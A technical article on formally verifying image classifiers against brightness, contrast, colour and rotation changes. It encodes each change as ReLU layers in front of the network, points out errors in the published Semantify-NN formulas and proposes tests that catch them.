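# Verifying image classifiers against colour, lighting and rotation changes by adding the change to the network as layers

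## What a verifier is asked to prove, and why a brightness change does not fit

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set, which is usually infinite. Testing checks only the individual inputs that are tried. A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights and a description of the set, and computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set. For image classifiers, the stated behaviour is nearly always that a small change to an image does not change its label.

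An image classifier receives an image x as a list of pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score, which we call c for the unchanged image. The margin over a rival class j is the score of c minus the score of j, f_c(x) − f_j(x), and the prediction stays at c as long as the margin over every rival is positive. A classifier is locally robust at x, with respect to some set of changed images, if the prediction stays at c for every image in the set. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of such proofs, state the task as a minimisation, in which the verifier finds the smallest margin anywhere in the set and checks that it is positive. The proof is local because it covers only one image and its neighbours, so each new image needs its own proof.

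The set is usually a norm ball, which contains all images within some distance r of x. The L-infinity norm measures the distance between two images by the largest difference at any single pixel, so its ball is a box in which each pixel can increase or decrease by up to r, independently of the others. A pixel box is slightly more general because each pixel varies independently within its own interval.

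A sound verifier never returns "proved" when the set contains a misclassified image. A complete verifier fails to return "proved" only when such an image exists, but Li and colleagues point out that complete verification is NP-complete, which keeps it from scaling to networks of ordinary size. Most practical tools are therefore incomplete. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin and return "proved" if the bound is positive and "unknown" otherwise. An "unknown" may mean that the network misclassifies an image in the set, or only that the bound is too far below the true smallest margin.

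### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Most incomplete verifiers use bound propagation. They start from the limits on the input and compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds for each layer in turn. The simplest version gives each neuron an interval that contains every value it can take. To bound a weighted sum from below, the verifier sets each input to the end of its interval that makes the sum smallest, and it uses the opposite ends for the upper bound. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can apply it to both ends of the interval to get the new bounds.

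These interval bounds are sound and take little computation, but they ignore how the neurons' values depend on one another. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a small example in which one node carries x, a second carries −x, and the output node adds them. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1].

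Linear bounds keep the connection. The verifier encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input instead of two constants, so that x and −x cancel and the output comes out as exactly 0. Weighted sums are linear already. A ReLU is not, and the verifier has to replace it with a relaxation, a pair of simpler bounds that enclose it over the range in question. Suppose the ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output equals z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0, so neither case costs anything. When l is negative and u is positive, two parallel lines enclose the function:

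λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz + u(1 − λ), where λ = u / (u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line has the same slope and runs through the origin. For l = −1 and u = 1, the lower line is 0.5z and the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows values up to 0.5. A lower line through the origin with any other slope from 0 to 1 is also valid, and well-known verifiers of this type, such as Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, differ partly in which slope they use.

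Once every ReLU has its two lines, the verifier can work back from the margin to the input and obtain a single inequality that holds for every image in the set:

margin ≥ a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 + … + a_n·x_n + b.

Minimising the right-hand side over a pixel box requires no search, because each pixel can be set to whichever end of its interval lowers the sum. A pixel that can move by r therefore subtracts |a_i| × r from the value at the original image. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, computation grows with the cube of the layer width for linear bounds, but with the square for intervals.

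When a range is too wide for one proof, the verifier can split it into parts and try to prove the property on each. If every proof succeeds, the property holds on the whole range. Narrower parts help because the gap between the two lines shrinks with the range, and it disappears for any neuron whose input no longer changes sign.

### Two pixels and one brightness shift

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, and a classifier's margin is the first pixel minus the second. The margin is 0.2, and the brightness can change by up to 0.2 in either direction.

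To pose this as a pixel-box problem, we give each pixel its own range, 0.4 to 0.8 for the first and 0.2 to 0.6 for the second. The proof fails because the worst combination in that box has the first pixel at 0.4 and the second at 0.6, which gives a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In that image, the first pixel got darker while the second got lighter, but a brightness change shifts both pixels by the same amount, ε. The margin under a brightness change is (0.6 + ε) − (0.4 + ε) = 0.2 for every ε, so the classifier is perfectly robust to brightness.

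The problem here is the property being checked, so a better verifier would not help. The misclassified image is in the box, and even a complete verifier would correctly report it as a counterexample.

The mismatch usually gets worse with more pixels. If the linear bound has coefficients a_1 to a_n, a pixel box of radius r can change the bound by up to r times the sum of their absolute values. Shifting every pixel by the same amount, up to r, can change it by at most r times the absolute value of their sum, in which positive and negative coefficients cancel. If a 32-by-32 grey image had coefficients of equal size and random sign, the sum of absolute values would be 1,024 times that size, while the absolute value of the sum would typically be around 30 times that size.

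*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) compares the effect of applying the same brightness shift to every pixel with that of adding independent noise to each one. It tests a classifier under development at Airbus, which sorts 32-by-32 grey images of what a taxiing aircraft might meet into aircraft, vehicles, people and nothing. With a shift of up to 0.1, the verifier proved 1,073 of 1,097 images robust and found counterexamples for the other 24. With noise of up to 0.1, it proved only 14 robust, found counterexamples for 829 and left 254 undecided. Even with a shift of up to 0.5, half the full scale, it proved 958 robust. Proofs took about 80 seconds on average for the 0.1 shift and about 1,900 for the 0.1 noise. Using the noise result to judge robustness to brightness changes would therefore greatly underestimate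 it.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse independent pixel changes with a change in lighting. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes its standard pixel box as an image "slightly brighter or darker by at most 0.1 per pixel", but each pixel in that box can brighten or darken independently. The same is true of an older benchmark called the brightening attack. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) defines it as allowing each pixel within δ of full brightness to take any value between its original value and 1. A proof against that attack therefore covers a different set of images from a proof against a change of exposure.

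Widening the ball until it contains the brightened images does not work either. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) compared a handwritten digit with two altered copies, one brightened and one with random noise added. The brightened copy was at an L-infinity distance of 17.16 from the original, and the noisy copy was at 16.02. A ball large enough to contain the brightened copy therefore also contains the noisy one, whose correct label is much less obvious.

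### The composed network

The remedy is to describe the change by the numbers that control it. A semantic perturbation is a change to an image governed by a few meaningful numbers, such as a brightness shift or a rotation angle, and those numbers are its perturbation parameters. Fix the image x, and let g_x be the function that takes the parameters ε to the changed image. For the two pixels, g_x(ε) = (0.6 + ε, 0.4 + ε). The verifier's task is then to prove that

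f_c(g_x(ε)) − f_j(g_x(ε)) > 0 for every rival class j and every ε in a given box.

The box now lies in parameter space. If standard layers can express g_x, placing them in front of the classifier as perturbation layers gives one composed network whose input is ε. The original image appears only as constants in the new layers. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, but the composed network has one input for a brightness change and two for brightness with contrast. The certified range is the set of parameter values for which the proof succeeds. This setup also covers the ordinary norm ball, which results from giving every pixel its own parameter.

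In the two-pixel example, ε has coefficient 1 − 1 = 0 in the linear bound on the composed network, so the verifier obtains the true margin of 0.2. Interval bounds passed through the same layers one at a time would still give −0.2, because the pixels would first get the ranges [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6], which is the pixel box again. The added layers encode how the pixels change together, but the verifier's bounds must preserve that relationship to obtain the tighter result.

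In 2018, Kouvaros and Lomuscio treated transformations as extra layers before the classifier. They encoded contrast, brightness, translation and scaling together with the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. By solving this program exactly for a 1,481-node network trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, they determined whether all 100 test images were robust to a narrow range of contrast and brightness changes. The solver took about a second per image on average, and only two images were robust. Exact solving became harder as the networks grew.

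In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into Semantify-NN, a general method for verifiers based on bound propagation. They presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. Its perturbation layers cover hue, saturation, lightness, brightness with contrast, and rotation, and they claim that any verifier built for norm balls can then handle these changes. They also claim that the certified ranges are two to three orders of magnitude larger than the same verifiers reach on pixel ranges, and that splitting enlarges them by a further 100 to 300%.

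The first of those figures looks high compared with the paper's own results. For hue, on a six-layer network trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, using a single radius for all pixels certified an average shift of 0.00316, on a scale where the full colour wheel measures 6. Using a separate radius for each pixel raised that to 0.028, and using the perturbation layers raised it to 0.347. Across the main results for hue, saturation and lightness, the layers without splitting certified changes roughly 40 to 110 times as large as the single radius did. The separate radii are the fairer comparison, and against them the gain was still large, at roughly 8 to 47 times.

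### Changes that one can simply enumerate

Mohapatra and colleagues divide semantic perturbations into those with discrete parameters and those with continuous ones. Translation by whole pixels has two discrete parameters, the horizontal and vertical shifts. Occlusion by a square patch has three, two for the patch's position and one for its size. An image has finitely many such variants, so one can run the classifier on all of them instead of computing bounds. This took under 1.4 seconds on average for every network they tried. Combining several changes multiplies the number of variants, and enumeration then takes a lot of computation.

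A rotation angle can take any real value. A classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° might still be wrong at some angle between them, and a finer grid only narrows the gaps where an error could occur. Mohapatra and colleagues class hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation as continuous changes of this kind, and build layers for them.

The division is less clear for real camera images than in theory. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) observed that stored pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so many parameter values produce the same picture. Brightness then has only 511 distinct shifts, from −255 to 255, and contrast has at most 65,536 distinct settings. They counted at most 95,496 angles worth testing for rotations of up to 2° either way on a 299-by-299 image. To check only brightness on an image that the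 software rounds this way, one can run the classifier 511 times instead of using a verifier.

The shortcut does not always work. The rotation count assumes that the software moves each pixel to the nearest grid position, but rotation more often blends neighbouring pixels, and the blend varies continuously with the angle. Brightness and contrast together already allow more than 33 million pairs of settings in the worst case. Elboher and colleagues also verified a brightness shift combined with independent noise in every pixel, which has far too many combinations to enumerate. These cases need a proof over the whole parameter range. How useful that proof is to a practitioner depends on how close the certified range comes to the range over which the prediction really holds, and on how many parts the parameters must be split into to get there.

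## Writing brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness as layers

Verifiers for ReLU networks handle two operations: weighted sums (with constants added) and ReLUs. Perturbation layers for a colour or lighting change must therefore compute each changed pixel with these two operations, taking only the perturbation parameters as inputs.

ReLUs can express any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces. The term ReLU(t − k) is 0 until t reaches k and then rises with slope 1, so adding a multiple of it bends a function at k and leaves everything to the left unchanged. The construction starts with the leftmost piece and adds one ReLU per corner, multiplied by the change in slope there. For a known image, changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness all reduce to functions of this kind.

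### Brightness and contrast

Mohapatra and colleagues model a contrast change as multiplying every pixel by 1 + ε_c, and a brightness change as adding ε_b. The result can leave the scale from 0 to 1, so they clip it, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A pixel x becomes

clip((1 + ε_c)·x + ε_b, 0, 1).

Call the value before clipping z. As z grows, the clipped value stays at 0 until z = 0, rises with slope 1 until z = 1, and then stays at 1. The slope changes by +1 at z = 0 and by −1 at z = 1, so the recipe gives

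clip(z, 0, 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

If z is 1.04, for example, the two ReLUs return 1.04 and 0.04, and the difference is 1.

The formula for z contains the product ε_c·x, and a linear layer cannot multiply two of its inputs. But the image is fixed, so x is a constant, and z is a weighted sum of the two parameters:

z = x·ε_c + 1·ε_b + x.

The layer reproduces the image change exactly. For a pixel of 0.6, the weights on contrast and brightness are 0.6 and 1, and the added constant is 0.6. If contrast rises by 0.1 and brightness by 0.05, z is 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.71. Under the same change, a pixel of 0.9 has z = 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.9 = 1.04, which is clipped to 1.

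A 32-by-32 colour image needs two ReLUs for each of its 3,072 values, or 6,144 in all. The subtraction that follows is a weighted sum, so one can merge it into the classifier's first linear layer, and the composed network then has only one more ReLU layer than the classifier. The added weights differ from pixel to pixel because they contain the image's values, so an ordinary convolution, which applies the same weights everywhere, cannot implement these layers. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore put fully connected layers in front of fully connected classifiers. For convolutional classifiers, they use a modified convolution whose weights and constants can differ between neurons.

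Contrast in this formula scales pixel values away from black, so raising it also brightens the image. Many photo editors scale values away from mid-grey instead, which leaves a pixel of 0.5 unchanged. Writing that version only requires changing the weight on ε_c from x to x − 0.5. The two versions produce different images for the same parameters, so a proof over a box of parameters for one may not hold over the same box for the other.

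The layer is no longer exact if each pixel also has its own noise δ and the contrast change acts on the noisy pixel. The value before clipping is then

(1 + ε_c)·(x + δ) + ε_b = x + x·ε_c + ε_b + δ + ε_c·δ,

and the last term multiplies two numbers that both vary. Weighted sums and ReLUs can only produce straight pieces, so no finite number of them equals that product. One remedy is to treat (1 + ε_c)·δ as a single noise term. If contrast changes by at most 0.1 and the noise is at most 0.01, that term never exceeds 0.011 in size, so a proof for independent noise of up to 0.011 covers every case. The proof is slightly harder than necessary but still sound. No product arises if the noise enters after the contrast change, or if only brightness changes, as in the combination that Elboher and colleagues verified. In both cases δ is simply another input with weight 1.

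### Hue

Hue, saturation and lightness (HSL) describe a colour by its position on the colour wheel, its vividness and its place between black and white. Let M be the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values, m the smallest, and d = M − m the spread between them. Then

lightness l = (M + m) / 2,

saturation s = d / (1 − |2l − 1|),

and hue h is (G − B)/d if red is largest, 2 + (B − R)/d if green is largest, and 4 + (R − G)/d if blue is largest, plus 6 if the result is negative. Mohapatra and colleagues measure hue on a scale from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60° of the colour wheel. Red lies at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2, cyan at 3, blue at 4 and magenta at 5, and at 6 the wheel returns to red.

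These conversions contain maxima and divisions, which would be awkward to write as layers. But they apply only to the unchanged image, so one can compute them before the verifier starts and enter the results as constants.

A hue shift keeps M and m and changes how the three channels share the range between them. With h' = h + ε_h, each channel becomes m + d·φ(h'), where φ is a multiplier between 0 and 1. The red multiplier is 1 from h' = 0 to 1, falls to 0 at h' = 2, stays there until h' = 4, and is back at 1 from h' = 5. Green and blue follow the same pattern, two and four units further round the wheel. One ReLU per corner gives

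φ_R = 1 − ReLU(h' − 1) + ReLU(h' − 2) + ReLU(h' − 4) − ReLU(h' − 5)

φ_G = ReLU(h') − ReLU(h' − 1) − ReLU(h' − 3) + ReLU(h' − 4)

φ_B = ReLU(h' − 2) − ReLU(h' − 3) − ReLU(h' − 5) + ReLU(h' − 6),

which hold for h' from 0 to 6. Each ReLU has ε_h as its only input, with weight 1 and a constant that depends on the pixel's own hue. The next weighted sum multiplies the ReLUs by d and adds m.

A dull red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has M = 0.8, m = 0.2, d = 0.6 and h = 0. A hue shift of 0.5, or 30°, gives h' = 0.5. None of the red ReLUs is active, so φ_R = 1. For green, only ReLU(h') is active, so φ_G = 0.5, and φ_B = 0. The new channels are 0.2 + 0.6·1 = 0.8 for red, 0.2 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.5 for green and 0.2 + 0.6·0 = 0.2 for blue. The new pixel is (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), an orange.

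### Saturation and lightness

When saturation changes and the hue and lightness stay the same, every channel moves towards or away from the pixel's lightness l. Its distance from l is proportional to the saturation. With s' = s + ε_s, the red channel becomes

R' = l + p_R·clip(s', 0, 1), where p_R = (R − l) / s,

and green and blue have the same form with their own constants. The clip is again ReLU(s') − ReLU(s' − 1). The red pixel has l = 0.5 and s = 0.6, so its constants are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Raising its saturation by 0.2 gives s' = 0.8 and the brighter red (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Lowering it by 0.6 gives the grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

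Changing the lightness moves the centre l and also changes how far the channels can spread around it. At lightness 0.5 they can spread over the full scale, but at 0 or 1 the only possible colours are black and white. The factor T = 1 − |2·clip(l', 0, 1) − 1|, where l' = l + ε_l, describes this limit. Its graph is a tent that rises from 0 at l' = 0 to 1 at l' = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at l' = 1. The red channel becomes

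R' = clip(l', 0, 1) + q_R·T(l'), where q_R = (R − l) / (1 − |2l − 1|),

and in ReLU form the tent is

T(l') = ReLU(2l') + ReLU(2l' − 2) − 2·ReLU(2l' − 1).

The red pixel's constants are 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. If its lightness rises by 0.2, then l' = 0.7 and T = 0.6, and the pixel becomes pink (0.88, 0.52, 0.52). Because ReLU(2t) equals 2·ReLU(t), the tent and the clip can share the neurons at l' = 0 and l' = 1, so three ReLUs per pixel, at l' = 0, 0.5 and 1, are enough for all three channels.

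Each of these layers is exact as long as only one of hue, saturation and lightness changes. Shifting hue and saturation together multiplies a function of ε_h by a function of ε_s, because the spread between the channels depends on the saturation, and the position of each channel within that spread depends on the hue. This is a product of two varying numbers, as with contrast and noise. The *Semantify-NN* code released by Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2020) has a single option for the colour change, which can be "hue", "saturate" or "lighten". Hue and brightness can be shifted together exactly, because the brightness shift only adds ε_b to each recoloured channel, though the clip then needs a second ReLU layer.

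### Why an exact layer can still give a loose proof

A verifier that uses linear bounds also has to relax the ReLUs in the perturbation layers, so the bounds loosen somewhat before they reach the classifier.

Take a pixel of 0.95 and let the brightness change by up to 0.1 either way. The value before clipping runs from 0.85 to 1.05. It is always positive, so ReLU(z) is simply z and costs nothing. The upper clip, ReLU(z − 1), has an input between −0.15 and 0.05, which changes sign. The two parallel lines that enclose it have slope λ = 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 and lie 0.05·(1 − 0.25) = 0.0375 apart. For the clipped pixel, this gives

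0.925 + 0.75·ε ≤ clipped pixel ≤ 0.9625 + 0.75·ε.

At ε = 0.05 the true pixel value reaches 1, but the lower line allows a value as low as 0.9625. At ε = 0.1 the upper line allows a value as high as 1.0375, which no clipped pixel can reach. In the final inequality for the margin, this one pixel can loosen the bound by up to 0.0375 times the size of its coefficient.

Interval bounds are looser. They bound ReLU(z) between 0.85 and 1.05 and ReLU(z − 1) between 0 and 0.05, then subtract them as if the two were unrelated. This gives a pixel range of 0.8 to 1.05, when the true range is 0.85 to 1.

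Pixels between 0.1 and 0.9 never reach a clip under this brightness change, so the layer loses no precision for them. The loss is largest for pixels that start exactly at black or white, where the gap is 0.05. Handwritten digits from MNIST have a mostly black background, so a large share of their pixels are affected this way. Running separate proofs for darkening and brightening removes this gap, because each background pixel stays constant in the first and rises in a straight line in the second. Leaving out the clip would also remove the gap, but the proof would then cover images with values above 1 or below 0 and miss the clipped images that a camera can produce or an image file can store.

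Hue has more corners, and its gaps can be larger. When the hue of the red pixel can shift by up to 0.5 either way, its green channel stays at 0.2 for negative shifts and rises to 0.5 at the largest positive shift. At ε_h = 0, the relaxation of ReLU(ε_h) has a gap of 0.25, which the spread of 0.6 scales to 0.15, so the upper line allows a green value of 0.35 when the true value is 0.2. The gap shrinks in proportion to the range, so it is 0.03 for shifts of up to 0.1 either way.

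How a function is written also affects the gap. Suppose h' runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Over that range, the green multiplier is a ramp that rises from 0 at h' = 0 to 1 at h' = 1 and is flat on either side. The layer writes the ramp as ReLU(h') − ReLU(h' − 1), and a verifier relaxes the two ReLUs separately. Each has a gap of 0.375, so the upper and lower lines for the ramp are 0.75 apart. But the lines (2/3)·h' and (2/3)·h' + 1/3 also enclose the ramp and are only 1/3 apart. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that the verifiers they build on need only a pair of linear bounds for each activation function, which does not have to be continuous. One could therefore give such a verifier the ramp as a single activation function, with the tighter lines as its bounds. With standard ReLUs, keeping each hue range at most one unit wide removes the extra looseness, because the corners lie at whole numbers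 and each pixel then has at most one corner inside its range.

The verifier must also relax the classifier's own ReLUs, and the resulting loose bounds can make a proof fail even when the perturbation layer adds no looseness, as with a brightness change that clips no pixel.

### Errors in the formulas, and tests that catch them

A sound verifier proves statements about the network it receives. If the perturbation layers contain a mistake, the proof is still correct, but it is about images that the intended change does not produce. Several formulas that Mohapatra and colleagues printed contain such mistakes.

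The most visible error is in the spread factor for lightness, which the paper gives as |2·clip(l', 0, 1) − 1| instead of 1 − |2·clip(l', 0, 1) − 1|. This turns the tent upside down, allowing the widest spread at black and white and none at lightness 0.5. The ReLU expression on the other side of the equation differs between versions of the paper. One version has the correct tent, so the two sides disagree, while another has an expression that also yields |2l' − 1|. The formula given above, ReLU(2l') + ReLU(2l' − 2) − 2·ReLU(2l' − 1), corrects the error.

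With the faulty factor and the correct constants, a lightness shift of zero turns the red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) into the grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Checking that a zero shift returns the original image therefore exposes the error. That check is not enough if the faulty factor was also used to compute the constants, because the two mistakes cancel at zero shift for most pixels. A second check is that raising the lightness to 1 should turn every pixel white. With the faulty factor and the correct constants, the red pixel becomes (1.3, 0.7, 0.7) instead.

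A different problem with the hue formula is that its ReLU form does not wrap around the colour wheel. Mohapatra and colleagues define h' as the shifted hue modulo 6 and state that the ReLU form holds for h' between 0 and 6. But the sum h + ε_h can leave that range, and the ReLUs do not bring it back. Consider a pixel (1, 0.2, 0), whose hue is 0.2. A shift of −0.5 should take the hue to −0.3, which is the same position on the wheel as 5.7, and give (1, 0, 0.3). In the unwrapped form, every ReLU receives a negative input and returns 0, so the result is (1, 0, 0). Above 6, the ReLUs cancel and the colour again stays at pure red.

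Without the wrap, the verifier can certify robustness to hue shifts it has not checked. The red pixel with hue 0 does not change under negative shifts, so half of a symmetric range goes unchecked at that pixel. This error is likely to matter for traffic signs, because reds lie on both sides of the break. It also grows with the range. The example command for hue from Mohapatra and colleagues tests shifts over a range of 3, half the colour wheel, and a positive shift of that size moves every pixel with a hue above 3 past the end.

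To repair the formula, one continues the pattern of corners beyond both ends. For shifts of up to 3 either way, h' runs from −3 to 9, and the red multiplier becomes

φ_R = ReLU(h' + 2) − ReLU(h' + 1) − ReLU(h' − 1) + ReLU(h' − 2) + ReLU(h' − 4) − ReLU(h' − 5) − ReLU(h' − 7) + ReLU(h' − 8).

The green and blue channels need the same treatment. The added ReLUs make verification only slightly harder, because the inputs to most of them keep one sign over the range that a given pixel covers, so the verifier doesn't need to relax them.

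One version of the paper also swaps the labels of the green and blue multipliers in the ReLU form, which contradicts its table of colours. As a result, a red pixel turns towards magenta instead of orange.

Grey, black and white pixels cause a third kind of failure. Their three channels are equal, so d is 0 and the hue formula divides by zero. Their saturation is also 0, so the constant p_R = (R − l)/s becomes 0/0. For black and white, the factor 1 − |2l − 1| is 0 too, which breaks the saturation formula and the lightness constant q_R. Many numerical libraries return "not a number" in such cases, and multiplying that by a spread of 0 still gives "not a number". These pixels are common in images with white backgrounds or deep shadows.

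Ordinary image software must handle the same cases. Teaching material from Purdue University on HSV, a related colour model, sets the saturation of black to 0 as a special case instead of dividing. HSV needs this rule only for black because it divides by the largest channel, while HSL also needs it for white. The photo library agx-photo wraps hue shifts at 360° and skips pixels whose hue signal is too weak to trust, with a cut-off of 0.0001. In an image with 8 bits per channel, unequal channels differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.004, so this cut-off would skip only exactly grey pixels.

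For hue shifts, a grey pixel's hue can be set to any number, because a spread of 0 cancels it. For lightness shifts, the constants should be 0, so that the pixel moves along the scale from black to white. For saturation shifts, the choice depends on what the change is meant to represent. With the constants set to 0, a grey pixel stays grey at any saturation. Conversion software often assigns grey a hue of 0 instead, which is red, so adding saturation turns the pixel reddish. Under either rule, adding saturation can visibly colour a nearly grey pixel. For example, (0.51, 0.50, 0.50) has a saturation of about 0.01, and raising that by 0.2 produces roughly (0.61, 0.40, 0.40), a visible red. Multiplying the saturation by a factor instead of adding to it can keep rounding errors in grey areas from becoming visible colours. This version needs no division, because R' = l + (R − l)·(1 + ε_s), followed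 by a clip, is again a weighted sum and two ReLUs.

The following cases make a short test set for the layers. The last column shows what the faulty version of each formula produces.

| Pixel | Change | Correct result | Faulty result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | lightness, 0 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | lightness, +0.5 | (1, 1, 1) | (1.3, 0.7, 0.7) |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | hue, +0.5 | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) |
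| (1, 0.2, 0) | hue, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0.3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | hue, any | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | not a number |
| (1, 1, 1) | lightness, −0.2 | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | not a number |

A fuller test compares the layer with an independent colour conversion on real images. For one pixel and one parameter, a finite number of comparisons is enough because both the layer and the true change are piecewise linear. If they agree at both ends of the parameter's range and at every point where either changes slope, they agree everywhere in between, apart from rounding.

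The program that produced the results may not match the printed formulas, so checking the formulas does not show whether the program is correct. These cases are worth running on the released code's hue, saturation and lightness options before anyone builds on it. The published hue and lightness results mean what they appear to mean only if the code that produced them passes.

### How far the colour proofs reach

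Mohapatra and colleagues tested the layers on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs. The CIFAR-10 networks classify 60 to 70% of test images correctly, and the traffic-sign networks 94 to 95%. The experiments used 200 random test images and random targeted attacks, which give each image one randomly chosen rival class. The resulting ranges therefore concern only the margin over that rival, and a range that holds against every rival could be smaller.

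They used two open-source verifiers based on linear bounds to compare the pixel box with a single radius (the naive box), the box with a separate radius for each pixel (the weighted box), and the perturbation layers. They tested these first in one proof and then with the parameter range split into parts (explicit splitting). A grid attack also tries evenly spaced parameter values and records the smallest one that causes a misclassification. The true limit for an image lies between the largest value the verifier certifies and the smallest value the attack finds.

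The table lists the average size of the change for three of the networks. A label such as 6 × 2048 means six layers of 2,048 neurons. Hue is measured on the scale from 0 to 6, and saturation and lightness on scales from 0 to 1.

| Change | Network | Naive box | Weighted box | Layers | Layers with splitting | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.0067 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
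| Hue | CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue | GTSRB, 4 × 256 | 0.01477 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00348 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Saturation | GTSRB, 4 × 256 | 0.00951 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00096 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
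| Lightness | CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness | GTSRB, 4 × 256 | 0.00250 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the naive box certifies a hue shift of 0.4° and the weighted box 2.8°, both too small for anyone to notice. The layers certify 24° in one proof and 108° with splitting, which is most of the way from red to green. The attack first succeeds at 118° on average.

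Without splitting, the layers leave a wide gap between the change that can be certified and the change at which an attack succeeds. In that same row, a single proof covers only a fifth of the hue shift at which the attack succeeds, even though the layer describes the shift exactly. Splitting closes most of the gap, which is consistent with the loss coming mainly from relaxing ReLUs over a wide range. With splitting, the certified lightness and saturation changes are at least 90% of the attack values for every network tested. For hue, the figure ranges from 67% for the six-layer network to 97% for the traffic-sign network.

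In Mohapatra and colleagues' results, the additional gain from splitting ranges from about 1.1 times, for saturation on traffic signs, to 5.2 times, for lightness on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. This is a wider range than the 1.5 to 5 times given in the paper's summary. The traffic-sign classifier is much smaller, with four layers of 256 neurons, and its saturation bound was already at 86% of the attack value before splitting, which left little room for improvement.

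Part of the remaining gap may come from the attack. Its grid step is about the size of the parts used for splitting, so the first failure it finds can lie up to one step beyond the actual first failure. The example command in the released code divides the hue range into parts of 0.2. If the experiment used the same size, the convolutional network's gap of 0.17 between proof and attack would be less than one step, and a finer grid might shrink it without any change to the proof.

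The certified values are better to quote than the paper's improvement factors over the weighted box, because some of those factors do not match the certified values beside them. For hue on the six-layer network, the paper lists a 51-fold improvement with splitting, but 0.974 divided by 0.028 is about 35. Of the other factors, some are the ratio and others are the ratio minus one.

Mohapatra and colleagues trained a second traffic-sign network with colour-shifted images added to its training data. With splitting, its certified ranges were 2.407 for hue, 0.458 for saturation and 0.362 for lightness, which are 4 to 9% larger than the ordinary network's. The attack also needed larger changes, by similar percentages, which suggests that the network had become more robust and not merely easier to verify.

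Mohapatra and colleagues plot their results for brightness and contrast but do not list the values. A change with two parameters has no single size, so they fixed the largest contrast change at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 and plotted the average brightness change that the verifier could certify along with it. Each result covers every permitted contrast combined with every permitted brightness. The contrast limits are narrow. A contrast change of ε_c shifts a pixel of value x by x·ε_c, so even the widest limit shifts a white pixel by at most 0.05 and a dark pixel of value 0.2 by at most 0.01.

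## Writing rotation as a layer, and why its bounds are loose

A colour or lighting layer changes each pixel using only that pixel's own values. A rotation moves the picture across the pixel grid, so each pixel of the rotated image is computed from different source pixels at different angles. Rotation still has only one perturbation parameter, the angle θ, and a perturbation layer can compute the rotated image exactly. But finding tight linear bounds for that layer is much harder than for a colour or lighting layer.

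### From an angle to a pixel value

Image software usually computes a rotation backwards. For each output pixel, it finds the point in the original image that the rotation moves there, called the sampling point, and computes a value at that point. Moving each source pixel forward to its new position would leave some output pixels with no value and give others two.

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, measure positions from the centre of the image, with u running to the right and v upwards. The pixels of a 28-by-28 image then lie at −13.5, −12.5 and so on up to 13.5 in each direction. For a rotation by θ, the output pixel at (u, v) has its sampling point at

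u' = u·cos θ + v·sin θ

v' = v·cos θ − u·sin θ.

This point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the software has to blend the pixels around it. The usual method is bilinear interpolation. If source pixel k has the value x_k and lies at (u_k, v_k), the output pixel is the sum of w_k·x_k over all source pixels, with the weights

w_k = max(0, 1 − |u' − u_k|) · max(0, 1 − |v' − v_k|).

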